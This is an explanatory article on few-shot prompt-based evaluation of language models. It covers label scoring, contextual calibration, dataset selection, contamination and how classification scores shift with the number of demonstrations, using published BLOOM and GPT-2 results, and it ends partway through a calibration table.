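# How few-shot evaluation of language models depends on the number of shots and the dataset

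## What few-shot prompt-based evaluation is

Few-shot prompt-based evaluation measures how well a language model does a task without training the model on that task. The evaluator writes a prompt that contains a few solved examples, called demonstrations or shots, followed by one unsolved question, called a test item. The model continues the prompt, and the evaluator compares the continuation with the correct answer. Repeating this for every item in a test set yields a score, usually the percentage of correct answers. A four-shot prompt contains four demonstrations, while a zero-shot prompt contains only the question and, often, an instruction.

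A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The computation uses millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training. The usual way to teach a model a new task is fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters using labelled examples. Few-shot evaluation leaves the parameters unchanged. The demonstrations are text placed before the question, and they affect the model's predictions only while they are in the prompt. The score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and the same model can score very differently with another prompt. Most of the difficulty in running these evaluations and interpreting their results comes from this dependence on the prompt.

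### One test item, from prompt to mark

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give this two-shot prompt for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a review is favourable:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The text ends where the answer belongs, so the evaluator looks up the probability that the next token is "Positive" and the probability that it is "Negative". Suppose the model assigns 0.30 to "Positive" and 0.10 to "Negative", with the remaining 0.60 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The evaluator ignores the rest, rescales the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, and records the answer as Positive. This matches the reference label, so the item counts as correct.

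In label scoring, the evaluator takes the class whose name the model assigns the highest probability as the next text. This gives a prediction even when the model, generating freely, might have written "great" or a line break instead of a label. Label scoring is therefore useful for models that don't reliably follow the format, but it also lets a model that can't do the task get about half the items right when there are two equally common labels.

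Labels longer than one token need a little more arithmetic. The evaluator adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(label) = log P(first token | prompt) + log P(second token | prompt and first token) + …

Each additional token lowers this sum, so longer labels are at a disadvantage. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare two common corrections. One divides the sum by the number of characters in the label. The other subtracts the label's log-probability without the question, so that a label doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase.

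A related correction, contextual calibration, matters for the tables in later sections. Zhao and colleagues replaced the review in the prompt above with the string "N/A". A neutral classifier would give each label 50%, but GPT-3, the model they were testing, gave Positive 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets for such an empty input, without changing the model or the demonstrations. If a review gets 55% Positive and 45% Negative, dividing gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for Positive and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for Negative, so the prediction changes to Negative.

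### The parts of a prompt

Zhao and colleagues divide a prompt into three components: its format, its demonstrations (they call them training examples) and the order of those demonstrations.

The format is a template with gaps for the inputs and answers, sometimes preceded by a description of the task. It also fixes the names of the labels. Zhao and colleagues wrote fifteen formats for the film reviews of SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. One puts the word "Sentiment:" before the label, another uses a question about whether the review is positive, with Yes or No as the answer, and a third imitates a web page on a film's critical reception and ends in "good" or "bad". A person would regard all fifteen as the same question, but a model assigns different probabilities to what follows because the texts differ.

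Evaluators usually pick demonstrations at random from the dataset's training set. The order of the demonstrations counts as a separate component because these models process text from left to right, so the first demonstration affects how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. A draw is one random selection in one particular order. Careful evaluators repeat the test with several draws and report the average.

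Two people can use the same model, dataset and number of shots and still run different tests. The full specification of a test, here called the protocol, covers the template, the number of shots, the demonstrations, the method of getting an answer from the model and the metric. Published protocols often omit some of these details, as the running example will show.

### Classification and extraction

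In a classification task, the answer comes from a short fixed list, so label scoring suits these tasks well. For example, one SST-2 item is a sentence that calls the film *Gangs of New York* "an unapologetic mess", and the right label is Negative.

In an extraction task, the answer is a span of words that the model must copy from the input. The standard example is ATIS, a collection of requests to a flight information system. The template presents a sentence such as "list a flight on american airlines from toronto to san diego", followed by "Airline name:", and the right answer is "american airlines". There is no list of labels to compare, so the model has to generate the answer. Zhao and colleagues take the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) and stop at the first line break. They score the answer by exact match, which counts it as correct only if it is identical to the reference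 text.

Exact-match scoring takes little computation and leaves no room for lenient judging, but it can mark answers wrong for reasons that have little to do with understanding. One item from MIT Movies, a set of spoken-style film queries, asks about a Soviet science-fiction classic that Steven Soderbergh later remade. The reference genre is "soviet science fiction", so a model that answers "science fiction" gets no credit. The reference director is Soderbergh, because his is the only director's name in the sentence. A model that answered Tarkovsky, who directed the original, would be marked wrong. The task measures whether the model can identify which words to copy and where to stop.

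A model that guesses scores about 50% on balanced two-way classification and nearly zero on extraction. Much of the gain in extraction score from the first demonstration may therefore come from format, because the demonstration shows the model what sort of span the evaluator wants and how long it should be.

### Where the practice came from

The method became standard with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared it with fine-tuning, which typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. They tested GPT-3 with few-shot prompts, which held as many demonstrations as would fit in the model's 2,048-token input window, typically 10 to 100. They also tested it with one-shot prompts, which held a task description and one demonstration, and zero-shot prompts,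 which held only the description. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% few-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 64.3% zero-shot.

Brown and colleagues reported the conditions side by side because they considered one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, the fairest comparison with people, who often get a task explained with a single example. Yet they also called zero-shot testing "unfairly hard" in some cases, because an instruction can leave the form of the answer open. Their example is a request for a table of world records in the 200 metres, where even a human would have to ask which columns to include. A low zero-shot score alone therefore does not show whether the model cannot do the task or has not identified it.

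Brown and colleagues left open whether few-shot "learning" means that a model picks up a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from its training. For most tasks, they found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores widened as models grew, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Which models, and who tests them this way

The method developed around base models, which are trained only to predict text. They continue whatever text they are given, and a question in a text is not always followed by an answer. In *Understanding BLOOM*, Dakle, Rallabandi and Raghavan (2022) asked a base model where the scientists behind string theory had studied. It responded with a question about the history of the field, then repeated that question until the output ended. Demonstrations help because they turn the prompt into a document in which answers follow questions.

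An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer in conversation. It can usually handle a plain request, which its developer expects to be placed in a chat template, a fixed format that marks where the user's text begins and ends. The test has to suit the type of model. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), for instance, tested instruction-tuned models with a direct question and base models with a statement to complete.

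A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The boundary between these last two types has blurred, since one model can now work either way. DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, have one mode that answers directly and two that reason first, at different lengths. Reasoning complicates label scoring because, when the answer comes after several hundred tokens of working, the probabilities of the next token indicate little about it.

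Developers still use few-shot prompts to measure base models before later training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on those models, lists the number of shots for each benchmark in its table of base-model results. Of the 24 benchmarks, 20 use at least one demonstration and ten use exactly five. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, uses five; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, uses eight; and two tests of factual recall use 25. Most of the benchmarks are scored by exact match. Label scoring is also still used. *MobileMoE* (2026), a report on small models for phones, compares three protocols for five-shot MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. One scores the options by their log-probability, and the other two let the model write out its reasoning.

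Such scores inform expensive decisions. A developer choosing a training corpus, for example, may train a small model on each candidate and keep the corpus whose model scores best. Qian and colleagues studied this approach with 26 models of two billion parameters each and 80 tasks in four languages. Five-shot prompts gave a consistently informative signal, which supports the practice in DeepSeek's table. But for six Norwegian models, two five-shot protocols produced largely opposite rankings, and the corpus that came first under one came last under the other. The protocols differed in how they presented the options, normalised the probabilities and averaged the scores. Fixing the number of shots is therefore necessary for a fair comparison but far from sufficient.

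The other group of users wants to know which model to use for a particular job, such as sorting customer messages or pulling dates out of documents. For them the few-shot test is close to the job itself, because they can put the best-performing prompt directly into use. Zhao and colleagues count this quick prototyping among the method's main attractions. Dakle and colleagues, who worked at the investment firm Fidelity, also had a practical reason for studying small models, because evaluating the largest version of BLOOM required more than three terabytes of storage.

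### The running example

Dakle and colleagues compared the smaller versions of BLOOM, an open model that the BigScience collaboration trained on 46 languages, with GPT-type models. Their few-shot experiment covers five base models. Two are versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, gpt2-medium (about 350 million parameters) and gpt2-xl (1.5 billion). The third is gpt-neo-1.3B, from EleutherAI's open replication of the GPT-3 design, and the last two are bloom-560m (560 million) and bloom-1b7 (1.7 billion). All are tiny by present standards, as the largest DeepSeek-V4 model has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as bloom-1b7. The study is still useful because its tables give scores at 0, 1, 4 and 8 shots for every model on every task.

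There are 18 tasks. Five are classification datasets:

| Dataset | What the model decides | Labels | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | topic of a news article | 4 | 7,600 |
| TREC | type of answer a question calls for | 6 | 500 |
| CB | whether a passage supports a statement | 3 | 56 |
| RTE | whether a passage supports a statement | 2 | 277 |
| SST-2 | sentiment of a film review | 2 | 1,821 |

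The other 13 are extraction slots. A slot is one kind of information to pull out of a sentence. Eleven of them come from MIT Movies, including genre, director, actor and year. The other two, airline and day of departure, come from ATIS and have 93 and 202 test items respectively.

Each task has a single template, which keeps the experiment simple but makes the scores depend partly on how well that template happens to work. Dakle and colleagues note that BLOOM's developers, using five templates, reported higher one-shot scores on CB for the same two BLOOM sizes.

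The code came from Zhao and colleagues and reports results with and without calibration in every run. The BLOOM scores in the main classification table are identical to those that a later table lists as calibrated. The GPT scores were presumably calibrated too, since the code produces both kinds of results. Reading the main table as raw model output would therefore be misleading, on some datasets by a wide margin.

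Dakle and colleagues do not state how many draws they averaged, but the number is almost certainly five. Zhao and colleagues used five random sets of demonstrations, and the instructions for their code, *few shot learning*, also use five, with the same four choices for the number of shots. The printed scores also fit five draws. CB has 56 items, so five draws make 280 answers, and 14 of the 15 CB averages with at least one demonstration are multiples of 1/280 up to rounding. For example, gpt2-medium's one-shot score of 40.71% is 114 out of 280.

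The standard deviations reported with the averages are a second trace. A standard deviation expresses how far a typical draw lies from the average of all draws. If five draws score 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, the average is 80 and the standard deviation is about 8. One formula divides by the number of draws and another by that number minus one, and for five draws the results differ by a factor of 1.118. Dakle and colleagues print some of the BLOOM results twice. For two of the film slots, opinion and origin, the standard deviations at four and eight shots differ between the two tables by this factor. With ten draws, the factor would have been 1.054.

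The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the average, and people often misread such tables by confusing it with the standard deviation. In the example with five draws, the standard error is about 3.5. It shrinks with more draws, while the standard deviation approaches the real spread. The zero-shot columns show a spread of 0.0 because there were no demonstrations to vary. Those scores still contain chance error because the number of test items is finite, and on CB a single item is worth 1.8 percentage points.

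## Choosing the datasets

Scores on a test set of n items can differ only in steps of 100/n percentage points. The test sets that Dakle and colleagues used range from a few dozen items to 7,600, so two scores reported to the same number of decimal places can be based on very different amounts of evidence.

| Test set | Items | Worth of one item (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 7,600 | 0.01 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.05 |
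| MIT Genre | 780 | 0.13 |
| TREC | 500 | 0.20 |
| MIT Director | 415 | 0.24 |
| RTE | 277 | 0.36 |
| ATIS departure day | 202 | 0.50 |
| ATIS airline | 93 | 1.08 |
| CB | 56 | 1.79 |

Averaging over five draws makes the increments between possible CB scores smaller, but every draw uses the same 56 passages. With so few passages, the standard error of a score near 50% is almost 7 points.

Dakle and colleagues don't give sizes for most of the film slots, but readers can work some out from the scores. On MIT Award, every zero-shot score is 0, 1.85 or 3.70, which implies about 54 items, since 1/54 is 1.85%. The two models tied for first at zero shots found two awards each. At four shots, the best and worst models are 4.8 points apart, or fewer than three items. By the same arithmetic, MIT Quote has about 43 items.

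### Chance level and class balance

Random guessing among k labels scores about 100/k percent. Always giving the most common label scores that label's share of the test set, which is called the majority baseline. The majority baseline is usually the better comparison, because a model that can't do the task often gives the same label for most inputs.

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) gives the majority baseline for RTE as 52.7%, or 146 of 277 items. RTE has two labels, and all twenty scores in the running example (five models at four numbers of shots) lie between 47% and 55%. The best score, 54.51%, is five items above the baseline. The zero-shot score of gpt-neo equals the baseline. At four and eight shots, gpt2-medium averages one item more than it would get by always giving the less common label. These scores are no evidence that any of the five models is doing the task, so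 RTE can't be used to rank them.

RTE can still be useful, because whether a dataset is too hard depends on the models being compared. A GPT-2 model that Dakle and colleagues fine-tuned on it reached 68%, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 85.6% with a few-shot prompt in Li and Flanigan's tests.

CB has a different problem, which is that its three labels are far from equally common. Three of the five models score 8.92% or 8.93% on it zero-shot, which is 5 of 56 items and well below the 33% expected from random guessing. A model that always gave the rarest label would get this score if that label had five items. Li and Flanigan's results are consistent with that count. Their majority baseline of 50.0% means that the most common label has 28 items. Four of their model scores on CB are 41.1%, or 23 items, as if those models had always given the second most common label, which would leave five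 items for the rarest.

Contextual calibration caused the collapse for bloom-560m, reducing its zero-shot score from 42.86% to 8.93%. If one label is very improbable after the empty input, dividing by that probability can inflate the label's score on every item. On CB, this probably happened to the label that is correct for the fewest items.

An evaluator can catch such failures by counting how often each model gives each label. In separate fine-tuning experiments by Dakle and colleagues, BLOOM models labeled every SST-2 review positive and scored a constant 50.9%. Another safeguard is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels. A label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that are right) and recall (the share of the label's items that the model labels correctly). A model that always gives CB's most common label gets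 50% accuracy, but its F1 is 0.67 for that label and 0 for the other two, so its macro-F1 is only 0.22.

Among the extraction slots, MIT Plot never gets off the floor. No model exceeds 2% on it at any number of shots.

### How the choice of datasets changes the winner

At four shots, gpt-neo leads on three of the five classification datasets and comes last on CB, 34 points behind gpt2-xl.

| Model | AGNews | TREC | SST-2 | RTE | CB | Mean of five | Mean without CB |
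|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-neo-1.3B | 66.8 | 51.0 | 86.7 | 52.6 | 13.9 | 54.2 | 64.3 |
| bloom-1b7 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 81.6 | 53.3 | 28.9 | 54.8 | 61.2 |
| gpt2-xl | 62.0 | 41.1 | 79.8 | 53.1 | 47.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| gpt2-medium | 56.9 | 39.8 | 58.0 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 50.6 |
| bloom-560m | 50.5 | 35.0 | 66.4 | 51.3 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Leaving out CB reverses the order of the top three models. There are 31 ways to select one or more of the five datasets, and gpt2-xl has the highest average in all 16 selections that include CB. Of the 15 selections without CB, gpt-neo has the highest average in 14, and bloom-1b7 has the highest when RTE is the only dataset.

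An average weights every task equally, but tasks on which the models' scores differ more have more influence on the ranking. Gpt-neo scores a combined 21.6 points higher than gpt2-xl on AGNews, TREC and SST-2, but 33.9 points lower on CB. As a result, gpt2-xl has the highest overall average, even though CB supplies only about half a percent of the test items and all five models score below its majority baseline of 50%.

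Other ways of averaging give different results. Pooling all the items puts gpt-neo first with 68.9%, but AGNews then makes up 74% of the items. Averaging each model's rank instead of its score produces a tie between gpt-neo and bloom-1b7. An evaluator who chooses the formula after seeing the scores can therefore decide which model ranks first.

The choice of tasks also affects rankings in much larger comparisons. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) took the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks that includes CB and RTE, and recomputed the averages for different subsets of tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and these produced six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 choices differed from one another in the top three places. Some of this reshuffling is unsurprising, because many of the models were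 variants of one basic design, and nearly equal models swap places easily. The winner also changed on Long Range Arena, a test of models for long inputs. The paper lists four rankings that each use four of its tasks, and in two of them the winner differs from the overall one. The paper uses the term "benchmark lottery" to mean that a method may look best because of the tasks that a research community happened to adopt.

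Recent models' results also depend on the choice of dataset. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests summarization on several datasets, and Mistral Small 3.1 ranks first on some and 27th on others. The rank correlation between two of the datasets is only 0.46, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the mix of questions in a benchmark and found that a model's accuracy moved over an average range of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, so the mix alone could account for gaps of that size between two models.

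Model rankings are also more stable on some datasets than on others. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) changed the sentence structure of questions but kept their meaning. The rankings before and after this change had a correlation of 0.99 on MMLU but only 0.87 on SQuAD, where the answer is a span of a passage. One model rose from 14th to 9th on SQuAD.

An average can still give a ranking that depends little on which datasets are included. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) ranked training corpora by the average score of the resulting models on 11 tasks, then repeated the ranking with each task left out in turn. The rank correlation with the full ranking never fell below 0.900, and its median was 1.000. This check requires no new evaluations once the scores exist. On the five datasets above, the correlation is 1.0 after leaving out any one of AGNews, TREC or RTE, 0.9 without SST-2 and 0.5 without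 CB, so the ranking depends heavily on CB.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resamples the test tasks to estimate how likely a model would be to keep its rank on a new set of tasks. The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one distribution. It can therefore estimate how much a ranking depends on which tasks a benchmark happens to contain, but not how much it depends on an evaluator's decision to use CB rather than another dataset.

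### Contamination

Old public datasets may also be in a model's training data, because models train on text from the web. Test data contamination occurs when the training data includes the test items themselves. Li and Flanigan study a broader problem, task contamination, in which the training data includes solved examples of the task. A zero-shot score then no longer measures how a model performs without examples.

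Researchers tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, nine released before 2021 (including RTE, CB and SST-2) and seven released later. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset came out before the model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. Models beat the majority baseline significantly more often on datasets that could have been in their training data, both zero-shot and few-shot.

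Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce training examples of each task, reasoning that a model that can do so has probably seen some. Among the newer datasets, 51 pairs of model and dataset showed no such sign of exposure, and the model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of them.

Li and Flanigan found no trend in the accuracy of fine-tuned models over the datasets' release years (R² = 0.001), which suggests that the newer datasets are not simply harder. A more serious weakness is that several models scored far below random guessing on some newer datasets. BLOOM's 7-billion-parameter version, for example, got 3.3% zero-shot on a three-way news sentiment task. A model that scores this low is producing few usable labels, so it may have failed because of the answer format rather than a lack of exposure during training. The direct searches of training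 data are also hard to interpret. Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, had eight SST-2 examples in its fine-tuning data and beat LLaMA by 14.6 points on SST-2, but it gained 24.2 points on another dataset for which the search found no examples.

Later work has complicated the before-and-after method. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models whose training data ended at different points in that period. Accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher on papers published after a model's cutoff date, though it should have been lower if the models were remembering papers.

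The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers. The drop appeared but was small, at 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with a known drop after the cutoff, but the drop was no longer clear when a model reworded the problems without changing the solutions.

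Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of one open model and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but for only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Forty papers is a small sample, though the gap is large. Verbatim copies of public text are the most exposed to memorisation, but Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that rewritten questions are free of contamination, and a stable score across the cutoff doesn't prove that a dataset is clean.

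That caution applies to other recent null results. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no significant difference between puzzles from before and after December 2024 (p = 0.129). *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published findings, found no consistent advantage for older findings once it separated easy tasks from hard ones. When a model's training data is public, researchers can check for contamination more directly by searching the data for test items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched a 1% sample of the Olmo 3 base model's main training data and three fine-tuning sets in full. It searched by similarity of meaning, which can find reworded test items that an exact-match search would miss.

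All 18 tasks in the running example are older than BLOOM's training data, so any of them could be contaminated. Any exposure to RTE evidently helped the models little. Whether a developer deliberately trained on a test task is a separate question that matters when comparing model families.

### Saturation and label errors

A dataset is saturated when all the models being compared score so high that their scores can differ only slightly. MIT Year is nearly saturated even for the small models in the running example, which all score between 91.4% and 94.0% at four shots. The same models range from 58% to 87% on SST-2, but five of the models in Li and Flanigan's few-shot tests already scored between 91.7% and 93.6% on it, including a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

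Old datasets such as AGNews, TREC and SST-2 are still in use. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested ten models on these three and two others to find out whether written reasoning improves classification. On the larger models, the simpler reasoning methods typically gained 1 to 3 points, which is small enough for errors in the reference labels to matter.

Suppose that a two-label test set has a share e of wrong labels, scattered at random. A model with true accuracy a then scores

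a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 6% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 94%, and a true gap of 3 points between two models shrinks to 2.6. A model that scores 97% on such a set must be reproducing some of the mistakes, perhaps because it has seen them. Dehghani and colleagues cite work by Northcutt and others that found label errors in ten widely used test sets, including in 6% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models with similar scores.

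A dataset with correct labels can still be a poor test. Dehghani and colleagues also note that in SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs like those in RTE, a classifier can often infer the label from just one of the two sentences. Another difficulty is that extraction and free-text tasks may have several legitimate answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if a benchmark uses one of these, chosen at random, as the reference and scores by exact match, two independent runs can't give perfectly correlated scores. Averaging such a task with others that have a single right answer can hide the noise in its ranking of models.

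*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) screened 56 benchmarks before comparing model rankings across them and excluded eight as unusable. Four were saturated, and the other four failed a check meant to catch benchmarks on which exact-match scoring rewards following the answer format more than ability. The check compared model rankings with those published by HELM, a large evaluation project.

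A similar check works for individual items. If a share p of the tested systems solves an item, the item's information about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and falls to half its maximum near 0.15 and 0.85. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses this formula to justify keeping only tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. *Benchmark^2* (2026) looks for items that stronger models fail and weaker ones pass. These items are worth checking by hand because a wrong label produces this pattern.

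*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a whole dataset by its ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. The noise is how much one model's score fluctuates across the last copies saved during its training, again relative to the mean. The ratio predicted fairly well whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones (a correlation of 0.79), but neither quantity did so alone.

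Someone testing finished models usually has no such copies, but could use the spread between draws as the noise. This can mislead if used alone. In the running example, dividing the four-shot gap by the average standard deviation gives CB the highest ratio of the five classification datasets, about 3.7, compared with 2.0 for AGNews. The models differ greatly in which label they favour on CB, and the ratio includes those differences in the signal, so the comparison with the majority baseline has to come first.

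### A procedure for choosing in advance

The choice has to be final before anyone runs the models under comparison. Otherwise the evaluator can pick the winner, even without meaning to.

1. Write down the decision that the scores will inform, and list datasets that resemble that job. Someone who needs to pull dates out of messages learns more from ATIS departure day than from SST-2.
2. For each candidate, record the number of items, the count of each label, the majority baseline and the release date. Read about a hundred items with their reference answers and estimate how many are wrong or have more than one acceptable answer.
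3. Run a pilot with a weak and a strong model that are not part of the comparison. Drop any dataset on which the strong model is near the baseline or the weak one is near the ceiling. Look at how often each label comes up, with and without calibration. With suitable pilot models, this step would have flagged RTE, CB and MIT Plot.
4. Check for datasets that share the same texts. Eleven of the 18 tasks in the running example are slots from MIT Movies, so a plain average over all 18 is mostly a score for film queries. Averaging those eleven first, and then counting the result as one task, avoids this.
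5. Fix the weights and the averaging formula, and keep small datasets out of the average if one or two items could change the order. Their scores can still appear separately.
6. After the run, publish the score on every dataset and repeat the average with each one left out. If the winner changes, report which dataset is responsible and don't name an overall winner.

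## How scores change with the number of shots in classification

Classification scores don't always rise as demonstrations are added. The table shows the average scores, in percent, that Dakle and colleagues report for three of their five classification datasets, with the standard deviation across draws in parentheses.

| Dataset | Model | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
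| AGNews | gpt2-medium | 66.5 | 65.3 (4.7) | 56.9 (3.1) | 49.1 (6.7) |
| | gpt2-xl | 68.9 | 66.5 (3.9) | 62.0 (10.0) | 60.2 (12.6) |
| | gpt-neo-1.3B | 47.6 | 52.5 (5.8) | 66.8 (9.3) | 67.7 (8.5) |
| | bloom-560m | 61.1 | 53.3 (4.2) | 50.5 (10.5) | 43.4 (6.0) |
| | bloom-1b7 | 65.0 | 70.2 (5.6) | 62.5 (7.0) | 68.6 (9.9) |
| TREC | gpt2-medium | 38.8 | 31.0 (3.8) | 39.8 (3.8) | 39.6 (3.0) |
| | gpt2-xl | 42.8 | 40.5 (3.7) | 41.1 (5.0) | 45.6 (1.9) |
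| | gpt-neo-1.3B | 44.0 | 57.7 (6.0) | 51.0 (3.7) | 52.2 (5.2) |
| | bloom-560m | 32.0 | 34.9 (5.4) | 35.0 (5.5) | 42.7 (8.7) |
| | bloom-1b7 | 35.4 | 46.5 (3.3) | 47.5 (11.3) | 57.3 (5.7) |
| SST-2 | gpt2-medium | 79.4 | 60.9 (11.6) | 58.0 (14.7) | 64.0 (13.1) |
| | gpt2-xl | 69.2 | 76.4 (2.5) | 79.8 (11.5) | 73.9 (12.9) |
| | gpt-neo-1.3B | 71.4 | 85.0 (3.6) | 86.7 (3.8) | 85.4 (2.7) |
| | bloom-560m | 67.1 | 63.0 (5.0) | 66.4 (5.5) | 69.5 (8.8) |
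| | bloom-1b7 | 77.7 | 64.7 (6.0) | 81.6 (8.2) | 83.6 (6.1) |

On AGNews, gpt2-medium falls from 66.5% at zero shots to 49.1% at eight, while gpt-neo rises from 47.6% to 67.7%, so gpt2-medium's lead of about 19 points becomes a lead of about 19 points for gpt-neo. The highest-scoring model on AGNews is gpt2-xl at zero shots, bloom-1b7 at one, gpt-neo at four and bloom-1b7 at eight. On SST-2, gpt2-medium ranks first at zero shots and last at every other setting.

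Excluding RTE, on which no model did the task, there are 20 combinations of model and dataset. The score is higher at eight shots than at zero in 16 of them, but the first demonstration lowers it in nine. The score rises at every step in six combinations and falls at every step in three, all three on AGNews.

Scores also vary widely between draws. Of the 75 averages with at least one demonstration, 17 have a standard deviation above 10 points, nine of them on CB. With five draws, a standard deviation of 10 points means a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 0.9-point lead of bloom-1b7 over gpt-neo on AGNews at eight shots is therefore no evidence that bloom-1b7 is the better model. The 17-point fall of gpt2-medium is much too large to be explained by an unlucky set of draws.

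### Why more demonstrations can lower the score

Zhao and colleagues found three biases in GPT-3, each of which makes some labels more probable whatever the test item contains.

Majority-label bias is the tendency to predict the most common label among the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four-shot SST-2 prompts with different mixes of labels, then counted how often it predicted Positive on a balanced set of reviews. The model predicted a class more often when more of the demonstrations had that label. A one-shot prompt is always unbalanced, and the model frequently repeated the label of its only demonstration. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% at zero shots to 25.9% at one, which they attribute to this repetition.

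Choosing demonstrations at random often produces unbalanced prompts. With two equally common labels, only three in eight four-shot prompts are evenly split. One in eight has the same label four times, and the chance of getting at least one such prompt in a set of five is nearly even. With more labels, some may be missing altogether. A four-shot TREC prompt omits at least two of the six labels, and even at eight shots, 38% of random AGNews prompts lack at least one of the four. Zhao and colleagues didn't balance the labels in their main experiments.

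Recency bias, the tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, is one reason the order of the demonstrations matters. When the demonstrations were three Positive reviews followed by one Negative review, nearly 90% of the predictions were Negative. The effect also appeared in LAMA, a test of factual recall that uses unfinished sentences such as "Khalid Karami was born in". With four demonstrations, the model gave the first demonstration's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than that answer was correct, and the fourth demonstration's answer 16.1 points more often.

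Common-token bias is a model's tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, which has the same number of items for each topic, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". A label name's frequency on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the model predicted it. This bias is present even without demonstrations, and adding them can increase it or partly cancel it.

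Together, the biases usually shift all the probabilities in one direction. For one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave many unfavourable reviews a probability above 50% of being Positive, so label scoring misclassified them. A cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy on the validation set, because the same probabilities already separated most of the favourable reviews from the unfavourable ones. Adding a demonstration can increase the shift and lower the score, even if it also helps the model distinguish the classes.

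### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration tries to measure this shift and undo it. The reasoning starts from the assumption that a label's probability is proportional to the product of a bias, which depends only on the prompt, and the evidence in the test item:

p(label | item) ∝ bias(label) × evidence(item, label)

An empty input such as "N/A" should contain equal evidence for every label, so the probabilities it receives are proportional to the biases alone. Dividing by them leaves the evidence:

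p(label | item) / p(label | empty) ∝ evidence(item, label)

With two labels, let p be the probability of Positive for the review and c the probability of Positive for the empty input. The calibrated prediction is Positive if p/c is greater than (1 − p)/(1 − c), which simplifies to p > c. Calibration therefore moves the cut-off from 50% to c. In the two-shot prompt from the first section, c was 61.8%, so calibration changes the prediction for a review with p = 58% from Positive to Negative.

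The method needs no labelled data, but the result depends on which "empty" text the evaluator picks. On one-shot SST-2, where the uncalibrated score was 66.5%, Zhao and colleagues got 69.1% with the word "the", 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." They chose to average the probabilities for "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string, which gave 79.0%. On AGNews, this average did nearly as well as the best rescaling they could find using labelled validation data.

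Their results for two sizes of GPT-3 appear below, with each cell showing the average score before and after calibration.

| Dataset | Parameters | 0 shots | 1 shot | 4 shots | 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 2.7B | 44.7 → 63.2 | 33.0 → 59.6 | 43.3 → 71.1 | 50.8 → 72.7 |
| | 175B | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| TREC | 2.7B | 31.0 → 38.8 | 24.3 → 36.8 | 25.8 → 38.6 | 29.3 → 44.3 |
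| | 175B | 47.4 → 57.4 | 57.7 → 75.7 | 60.2 → 69.7 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| CB | 2.7B | 44.6 → 50.0 | 33.8 → 33.0 | 43.5 → 54.2 | 43.9 → 53.0 |
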